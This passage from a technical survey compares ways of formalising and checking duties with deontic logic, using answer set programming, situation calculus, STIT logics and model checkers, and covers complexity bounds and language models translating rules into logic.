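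Engesser and Ciabattoni also tolerate conflicts, but keep factual detachment. The designer lists conditional norms, and a duty holds whenever its condition is true. With Billie at home, the duty to go and the prohibition on telling are both in force. The duty to tell, which is conditional on going, does not apply, and the program can still report that Billie has breached the duty to go. With asparagus on the plate, using your fingers is both obligatory and forbidden. The norms' weights resolve this conflict if the designer has given the asparagus norm more weight. An exception counts as a small breach that the agent accepts to avoid a larger one. Because the language is restricted, validity in the basic logic without beliefs reduces to classical propositional logic, for which fast solvers exist.

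### Constraints that switch themselves off

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming with two kinds of negation. In ASP, `-go` means that "go" is provably false, while `not go` means only that the program cannot prove it. A solver computes *answer sets*, which are sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and have support from them. Gupta and colleagues encode Chisholm's case in four lines:

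```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The second and third lines have nothing before the arrow, which makes them constraints. They exclude any answer set in which Billie goes without telling, or stays at home without keeping quiet. The first line also acts as a constraint. It would derive `-go` from the absence of `-go`, which is impossible in an answer set, so an answer set must either contain `go` or get `-go` from another line. The fourth line provides `-go`, so the first line no longer excludes anything. If the program is free to assume telling or not telling, the only answer set has Billie staying at home and keeping quiet. The code runs in s(CASP), an existing ASP system.

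The program avoids the contradiction by dropping the duty to go. Gupta and colleagues say that it stops enforcing an obligation when somebody violates it, and they find this natural. But this causes a problem when an agent is still deciding what to do. If we remove the fourth line and let the program choose whether Billie goes, it finds two acceptable worlds, one in which Billie goes and tells and one in which Billie does neither, and it doesn't rank the first above the second. An agent that used answer sets as plans could therefore free itself of the duty to go by planning to stay at home. A penalty for not going would rank the first world higher, and Gupta and colleagues mention earlier work that uses soft constraints to prioritise some answer sets over others.

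They treat the asparagus in the same way:

```
asparagus :- not -fingers, not asparagus.
```

The code switches off the ban on eating with fingers when asparagus is served, just as it switches off the duty to go when someone stays at home, so it no longer shows that only the second is a breach. In a longer example, someone who has borrowed a car must return it, if possible before noon and with the battery charged. Each duty switches off under a named condition such as `fail_to_return_car`, which the program derives if the car is wrecked. A programmer could use this naming to separate excuses from breaches, and every answer set would then show which had occurred.

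Exceptions in real rulebooks often come from later amendments. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) shows, with proofs, how a system can use the order and scope of norms to resolve conflicts between them. If your host first forbids eating with your fingers and then tells you to eat asparagus that way, the later, narrower obligation adds an exception to the prohibition. If the instructions come in the opposite order, the later, wider prohibition cancels the asparagus rule completely. A program therefore has to record the order in which norms were issued.

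### Duties that depend on actions

So far the designer has written every conditional norm as a sentence about states of affairs. Two logics from 2026 start from actions.

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) uses a mostly first-order language in which a *situation* is the sequence of actions performed so far. Some actions create duties. In the paper's example, an agent that unlocks a door becomes obliged to get it locked again. Formally, the action changes which situations are "deontically accessible", and a sentence is obligatory if it is true in all of them. Obligations persist until something explicitly stops them, so the designer does not have to list every action that leaves them unchanged.

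They supply axioms and a reasoning method called *regression*, which replaces a question about a later situation with one about an earlier situation. Suppose an agent unlocks a door and then walks away, and we want to know whether the door ought to be locked. Walking away does not end the obligation, so the question reduces to whether the door ought to be locked just after the unlocking. It ought to be, because unlocking creates the obligation. In general, regression leads back to a first-order question about the initial situation, which an ordinary theorem prover can try to answer, though it may never stop.

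Conflicts are just as hard to handle when duties persist. If a fire alarm obliged the agent to keep the same door open, no accessible situation could satisfy both duties. There would then be no accessible situations, so every sentence would be trivially true in all of them and everything would be obligatory. Kalala and colleagues deliberately do not rank situations by how ideal they are, which simplifies the axioms but removes the ranking that system E uses to handle second-best duties.

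Deontic Action Model Logic ranks an agent's available actions. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, gives each world a number for how desirable it is. An action's value is the average of these numbers over the worlds the agent considers possible after it, all counted as equally likely. The agent ought to perform action α under condition φ if α has the highest value of the available actions and φ holds afterwards.

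The miners' puzzle shows that comparing average values can yield a duty where dominance yields none. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and leaving both open kills one. If we count survivors, blocking either shaft has an average value of 5 and leaving both open has a value of 9, so the agent ought to leave both open. Dominance doesn't yield this duty, because blocking either shaft might turn out better than leaving both open. If the agent then learns that the miners are in shaft A, blocking it has a value of 10, so the agent ought to block it.

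The condition φ must be true after the action, but unlike the condition in ○(φ/ψ), it does not restrict which actions the agent compares. The logic therefore has no direct way to pick the best remaining action when the agent will not do the best one. It also does not cover simultaneous choices like Jade's and Kai's. Cignarale proves that the logic's axiomatisation is sound and complete, but this does not by itself provide a decision procedure.

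### Counter-models when conclusions can be withdrawn

The miners' duty disappears when new information arrives, and so does the duty not to eat with your fingers when the meal turns out to be asparagus. But in system E, as in Horty's logic, new premises never invalidate a proof. The new information changes the condition inside the formula, so ○(¬fingers/⊤) can hold while ○(¬fingers/asparagus) does not. A counter-model therefore still shows that a conclusion does not follow from the premises.

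In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) build exceptions into the rules of inference. Each norm becomes a rule with a list of statements that must not follow from the facts. One of their examples is the religious rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing verses of scripture), unless it is night. Each line of a proof carries two lists, one of statements that must follow from the facts and one of statements that must not. From the facts that somebody is male and praying, the calculus derives that he ought to wear tefillin, with "it is night" on the second list.

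To confirm that "it is night" does *not* follow, we need a case where the man is praying and it is not night, which is a counter-model in the ordinary sense. A proof of a duty now depends on counter-models, and adding the fact that it is night eliminates the one this proof needs. The norm also applies if nobody has recorded the time, much as driving passed Yara's compliance test when nobody had entered the road closure.

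Refuting a duty also takes more work. Where norms block one another, the rules can lead to several *extensions*, which are sets of conclusions reached by applying as many rules as possible without violating their conditions. In an example from Piazza and Sabatini, one default rule concludes p unless q, a second concludes q unless r, and a third concludes r unless p. Each rule can be applied alone, but no two can be applied together, so there are three extensions, one with p, one with q and one with r.

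A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what all the extensions have in common, so the extension with q is enough to refute p. A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one extension, so showing that some further conclusion s is unsupported requires checking all three extensions. Piazza and Sabatini choose the credulous reading for norms because they think scepticism would rule out too many genuine obligations. They prove that their calculus derives exactly the credulous conclusions, but they don't supply a program.

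The two readings also need different certificates. One extension is enough for a credulous "yes" or a sceptical "no". A credulous "no" or a sceptical "yes" depends on every extension, so a single one cannot establish it. An extension is a valid certificate only for the facts that produced it, so a program that checks one needs the complete list of facts as well as the derivation, and has to check again whenever a fact is added.

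## The three methods on one problem, and what each costs

The two cyclists, Jade and Kai, can serve as a test for all three methods. The problem has three premises:

- ⊗_j jade-left: Jade ought to ride on the left.
- ⊗_k kai-left: Kai ought to ride on the left.
- □((jade-left ∧ kai-left) → ¬collision): if both ride on the left, they do not collide.

It follows that a collision is avoidable (◇¬collision), but not that Jade has a duty to ensure that there is no collision (⊗_j ¬collision).

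### What the search returns

Without implications, the first question is whether this formula is valid:

⊖_j ¬jade-left ∨ ⊖_k ¬kai-left ∨ ◇(jade-left ∧ kai-left ∧ collision) ∨ ⊗_j ¬collision

The search tries to make all four parts false at a world w. The decisive steps concern one new world:

1. To make ⊗_j ¬collision false, the search adds a world u that is ideal for Jade and where the riders collide.
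2. Jade rides left in all her ideal worlds, so she rides left at u.
3. If Kai also rode left at u, they would be safe. The rule for ∧ therefore closes every branch except the one in which Kai rides right.

The search then adds an ideal world v for Kai and the worlds that independence requires. None of them conflicts with u, so the search stops and returns a counter-model. The gap in the printed loop check does not affect this search because the formula contains no [i].

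The four-world model of the cyclists is a smaller counter-model, in which w3 corresponds to u. With no limit on choices, the search produces at least nine worlds, because each of w, u and v adds a choice cell for each rider and independence requires a world for each of the nine combinations. There the riders collide only at u, because the premises include conditions for their safety but none for a crash.

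For the second question, ◇¬collision replaces the last part of the formula. Now the search finds a proof:

1. The rule for ∨ puts the four parts on the list at w.
2. The existence rule adds a world u that is ideal for Jade and a world v that is ideal for Kai.
3. Independence adds a world z in Jade's cell at u and Kai's cell at v.
4. By closure, z is ideal for both riders.
5. The rules for ⊖_j and ⊖_k add ¬jade-left and ¬kai-left at z.
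6. The rule for ◇, used twice, adds jade-left ∧ kai-left ∧ collision and ¬collision at z.
7. The rule for ∧ splits the proof into a branch for each of the three conjuncts. In each branch z has a sentence and its negation on its list, so all of them close.

Step 3 is necessary. Without independence, there could be only two worlds, a and b, each a separate cell for both riders. Suppose a is ideal only for Jade, who rides left there while Kai rides right, and b is ideal only for Kai, with the sides reversed. If they collide in both worlds, all three premises are true, but no collision-free outcome exists.

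### What a proof assistant adds

A person who works from Murakami's axioms would probably write a different proof of the second claim:

1. Assume the three premises.
2. Ought implies can, so ◇[j]jade-left and ◇[k]kai-left.
3. By independence, ◇([j]jade-left ∧ [k]kai-left).
4. Whatever an agent sees to is true, so ◇(jade-left ∧ kai-left).
5. With the third premise, this gives ◇¬collision.

The author cites ought-implies-can as a lemma, but the proof search has to repeat the argument behind it. The proof assistant checks the five steps and requires a little more detail at steps 4 and 5, where the reasoning takes place inside ◇.

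The proof assistant gives no verdict on the first question, but it can show where a bad argument goes wrong. For example, someone might argue that because Jade and Kai each ought to ride left, Jade ought to ensure the safe outcome. The proof requires ⊗_j kai-left (Jade ought to ensure that Kai rides left), and the proof assistant rejects the step from Kai's duty to Jade's. The argument can be repaired in two ways. If we assume that Kai is certain to ride left (□kai-left), Jade does have the duty to ensure the safe outcome. Without that assumption, she still has the weaker duty ⊗_j(kai-left → ¬collision), which is to ensure that there is no collision *if* Kai rides left.

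In Isabelle, the user could also define the four-world model and prove that the premises are true in it and the conclusion is false. That would answer the first question with a checked proof, but a person or Nitpick would have to find the model first.

### What a model checker adds

The user of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program has to describe the road as an automaton and choose weights that give rise to the duties, because the program does not accept duties as premises. The keep-left values used earlier are suitable weights. From the starting state, Jade's action "left" leads either to a state where both riders are on the left or to one where Kai is on the right, and "right" likewise has two outcomes. Kai's choice therefore becomes chance in Jade's automaton, and a question about Kai's duties needs a second automaton.

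The program returns false for ⊗_j X ¬collision because riding left can lead to a crash. The second question involves no duty, so an ordinary model checker can test ∃X ¬collision. It returns true and can identify the state where both riders are on the left.

Both answers agree with those of the proof search, but they apply to only one road. If Jade's left lane is instead a protected track, nobody can hit her there, and the first answer changes to yes even though the three premises remain true. A "yes" from a model checker therefore never shows that a conclusion follows from the premises.

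A "no" can show that the conclusion does not follow, provided that the premises are true in the model. Checking the premises takes three more queries. The printed algorithm fails here because its rule for ties makes it return "no" when asked whether Jade ought to ride left. With the rule corrected, it returns "yes" for the premises, so the automaton is a counter-model.

### The methods side by side

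| | Proof assistant | Model checker | Terminating proof search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Premises, a conclusion and a proof, or hints for finding one | An automaton with weights, a state and a possible duty | One formula |
| Output | A theorem, or an error at a particular step | Yes or no | A proof or a counter-model |
| Does it stop? | Yes when checking a finished proof, not always when looking for one | Yes | Yes, once the loop check is repaired |
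| What it can express | Any logic that the user can encode, including quantifiers and time | Duties about the future of one finite-state system, some with conditions | Choices and unconditional duties at a single moment |
| What the user must trust | The proof checker, the encoding and the premises (in Athena, also any outside provers) | The automaton, the weights and the whole program | A short certificate checker and the premises |
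| What a negative answer means | This proof fails, but the claim may be true | The agent lacks this duty in this state of this model | The conclusion does not follow from the premises |

The row on trust depends on what each program outputs. The search returns a certificate, but the model checker returns only "yes". Verifying that answer independently would require recomputing the range of values of every action and rechecking every optimal one. The error about ties matters so much in practice because users can't detect it from the output.

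A proof assistant can also express statements *about* a logic. In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, for example, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) replace the independence axiom with a simpler one, which for two agents is ◇φ → ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩φ. In the road example, this means that any world can be reached from any other by moving first within one rider's choice cell and then within the other's. They derive the old axiom from the new one in seven lines for two agents, then extend the result to any number of agents by induction. A proof search could derive the axiom for two agents, for three, and so on, but no formula of STIT logic states the result for every number of agents. Bringsjord and colleagues had this kind of reasoning in mind when they required an interactive system for overseers to support induction and recursion.

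### How hard it is to decide what follows

Complexity theory measures how the computation required grows with the length of a formula. The main results for STIT logic concern *satisfiability*, the question of whether some model makes a formula true. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a test for satisfiability also settles validity.

Balbiani and colleagues proved that satisfiability is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more. Their results cover □, [i] and *deliberate* seeing to it, but not operators for time, groups or duties.

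NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. With a single agent, every satisfiable formula has a model whose size grows at most with the square of the formula's length, and this model can serve as the certificate. With several agents, a satisfiable formula of n symbols is guaranteed to have a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds. For forty symbols, that limit is about a trillion worlds, although four are enough for the cyclists example. A nondeterministic machine can guess a model of up to 2ⁿ worlds and check it in exponential time, so satisfiability with several agents is in NEXPTIME.

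The bound cannot be made polynomial. Two agents' choices form a grid, with Jade's as columns and Kai's as rows. The operator [j] ranges over a column and [k] over a row, and Maarten Marx had already proved that satisfiability in such grids is NEXPTIME-hard. Since NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP, no polynomial-time procedure can decide the question for every formula.

Adding Horty's dominance ought does not change these bounds, as a short translation shows. For each agent i, introduce a new atomic sentence ideal_i. Then replace every ⊗_i φ by

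□(ideal_i → φ)

and add the condition

◇ideal_i ∧ □(ideal_i → [i]ideal_i).

The condition requires that some world is ideal for i and that if one world in a cell is ideal for i, all of them are, as in the relational models. The new formula is satisfiable if and only if the old one is, and it is only slightly longer, so deontic STIT is no harder than STIT without duties. It is also no easier, because it contains all the formulas without duties. Checking validity is co-NP-complete for one agent, such as Yara with the hammer, and co-NEXPTIME-complete for two or more.

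Lyon and van Berkel's search may need more than this, because their termination argument allows family trees of worlds whose depth is exponential in the length of the formula. A branching tree of that depth can contain doubly exponentially many worlds, far more than the 2ⁿ that always suffice. This is an upper bound for a procedure that nobody has implemented, and the actual number may be much smaller for ordinary knowledge bases.

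### Groups and time

With three or more agents, adding operators for what groups see to makes satisfiability undecidable, by the translation of Herzig and Schwarzentruber mentioned earlier. Holding two agents' choices fixed while varying only the third's requires an operator for a group of two. With such operators, a formula can describe moves along a single axis of a three-dimensional grid, and the logic of those grids is undecidable. Two agents don't require a group operator for this, because holding Jade's choice fixed already means varying only Kai's.

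Group STIT also lacks the finite model property (Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber 2013, *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*), so even an ideal search for finite counter-models would fail to refute some invalid formulas.

Limiting the number of choices restores decidability. Grossi and colleagues encode each agent's choice in a few atomic sentences, much like numbering the options in binary. The formula "group J sees to it that φ" then means that φ holds in every world that matches the present one on the atomic sentences of J's members. The cyclists' choices need only two atomic sentences, jade-left and kai-left. No other world matches w1 on both, so at w1 Jade and Kai together see to it that there is no collision, although neither does so alone.

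If each agent has at most 2^m choices, for some fixed m, this translation gives a logic whose satisfiability problem is in NEXPTIME. Grossi and colleagues add that the problem drops to NP when the sets of atomic sentences in the operators have a fixed maximum size. They do whenever the number of agents and the limit on choices are both fixed in advance. For two cyclists with two lanes, even questions about what they can do together are therefore no harder in principle than ordinary propositional logic, which has excellent solvers. Designers of real systems often know how many agents and options there are, so this route deserves more attention than it seems to have received.

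They also show that reasoning in their logic needs only polynomial memory when, for any two sets of atomic sentences in the formula's operators, one set contains the other. A formula about the cyclists falls outside this case if it mentions both Jade and Kai individually.

Less is known about logics with temporal operators. Satisfiability remains NEXPTIME-complete if the only temporal operator is "at the next moment" and there are no groups. Lyon and van Berkel list the decidability of various temporal extensions of deontic STIT as an open question.

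### Why model checking looks cheaper

Model checking avoids most of this work because the user has already supplied the model. In a single-moment model with N worlds, a program can evaluate a formula with n symbols in roughly n·N² steps by checking whether each part is true at each world. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's method also handles time. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the formula but, apart from the time spent finding the extreme values, only linearly with the size of the automaton.

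However, the difficulty moves into the model, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Someone also has to build the automaton, and complexity bounds do not include that work. How model checking compares with the other methods therefore depends on whether a model exists. A manufacturer that already has a finite-state controller can test its duties with little extra work, but a lawmaker who wants to know what a rule implies for every road has no model to check.

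Worst-case bounds also predict little about a particular formula. Both of the cyclists' questions take only a few steps to answer, and no published benchmark shows how hard realistic norms are by comparison.

### Combining the methods

The labelled proofs of Lyon and van Berkel would be easy to check in Isabelle. Each label becomes a variable for a world, and each sequent becomes a statement about those worlds. Somebody would have to prove each rule of the calculus once, as a lemma about the embedded logic. Isabelle could then replay every proof the search finds as a chain of these lemmas.

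The search's shortcuts can also be stated as lemmas, so cut elimination is unnecessary. The result could then become one step in a larger argument involving quantifiers or time, neither of which the search can express.

A program that evaluates formulas at worlds is enough to check a counter-model. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker is currently unsuitable for this, because turning ideal worlds into numbers creates ties that the algorithm, as printed, handles incorrectly.

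A model checker can also check the premises of a proof. The proof of ◇¬collision covers every system in which the three premises are true, so an engineer who checks them on a particular traffic controller's automaton can rely on the proof for the conclusion. This saves no work here, because a model checker can test such a simple conclusion directly. It becomes useful when many designs share the same premises, or when the model checker's language can't express the conclusion, as with statements about deliberate groups or an unlimited number of vehicles.

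### Two small slips that reverse the answers

None of these combinations protects against a wrong premise. Lyon and van Berkel's own account of the cyclists shows how little it takes. In a footnote, they express the avoidance of a collision as follows:

□(¬collision → (both left ∨ both right))

This is true in their model, but it makes being on the same side only necessary for the riders' safety, not sufficient. If it replaces the third premise, ◇¬collision no longer follows, because a model in which the riders collide in all four worlds satisfies the footnote's formula and both duties.

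The second slip is that the text lists w1 and w3 as the worlds without a collision, while the model's definition makes w1 and w4 the safe ones. Anyone who built the model from the text would make both worlds in Jade's ideal cell safe. In that model, Jade would have a duty to prevent a collision, and a model checker would correctly report it.

Neither slip affects Lyon and van Berkel's theorems, but between them they reverse the answers to both questions. Each produces a formula or model that looks reasonable.

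### Language models as translators of norms

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues expected that machines would not be able to work directly with natural language for the foreseeable future, so people would have to formalise ethical codes. Language models can now produce a first draft of the formalisation. It is harder to establish how good these drafts are, because much of the evidence comes from tasks smaller than translating a whole norm.

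*PolicyKG* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn institutional policies into constraints that a program can check. One test covers only the step of identifying a rule's deontic type. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, classified 86.9% of 443 rules correctly, leaving about 58 errors. A simple statistical classifier, trained on word counts and six features for deontic markers, reached 90.3% on the same rules in cross-validation. On a sample of 50 rules, two other small models scored 88% and Mistral scored 84%, but the difference was not significant.

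These figures show that a language model isn't automatically the best tool for the job, although the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled rules from the same collection, and the strongest models of 2026 may perform differently. Even a modest error rate adds up in a knowledge base. At 86.9% accuracy, if errors were independent, ten rules would all receive the right type only about a quarter of the time. In the cyclists' problem, a single error, such as translating Kai's duty as a permission, would be enough to break the proof that a collision is avoidable, because the proof would lose the step in which Kai *can* guarantee riding left.

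The wording of the rule is one source of such errors. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked language models whether sentences were deontic, with and without words such as "must" and "ought". They used 445 sentences from each of several collections. Among everyday sentences that the researchers treated as non-obligations, GPT-4o classified 2% as deontic without such a word and 98% with one. In a collection of sentences about duties, the figures were 6% and 99%.

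The second pair of figures is at least as worrying as the first, since a model that relies on keywords will miss duties stated without them, such as "Keep left", which has no "must" or "ought". In a separate comparison on a scale from 0 to 5, people gave sentences about duties that contained no keyword an average of 3.11, while GPT-4o gave them 0.30.

The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because adding "must" to a sentence changes its meaning. People's scores for the everyday sentences also rose when "must" was added, from 1.90 to 3.33, but GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The effect persisted when the researchers asked the stricter question of whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, but giving the models worked examples with reasons reduced it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and recognising a norm is only the first step in translating it.

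*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) attempts the whole translation by dividing legal texts into short provisions and having language models encode each one in a logic that allows exceptions. Short provisions are easier to translate and check, but an exception may be in a different provision from the rule it limits, so someone also has to check how the provisions fit together.

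*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into the programming language Prolog. Its prompt takes the model through four stages:

1. Identify who does what, and whether the rule expresses a duty, a permission or a prohibition.
2. Complete the scene by stating facts that the rule leaves implicit, for example that a line marking forbids crossing into the oncoming lane to overtake.
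3. Map the result to logical predicates, with a short explanation in ordinary language.
4. Write the formal output.

The second stage addresses the problem in Yara's closed-road example, where a missing fact made a forbidden choice look permissible. It also creates a risk, because a plausible fact invented by the model becomes a premise like any other. The third stage produces an explanation that a reviewer can compare with the original rule, but the model may explain the rule correctly even if it has encoded it wrongly.

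The three methods can help find such mistakes if people test a translation on questions whose answers they already know. For example, everyone agrees that two cyclists who both obey the rule can pass safely. If the translation contains the footnote's formula, a search for a proof of ◇¬collision fails and returns a model in which obedient cyclists crash. A reader can tell from that model which premise is missing, without having to spot a reversed arrow in a formula. An error that affects none of the test questions will remain undetected.
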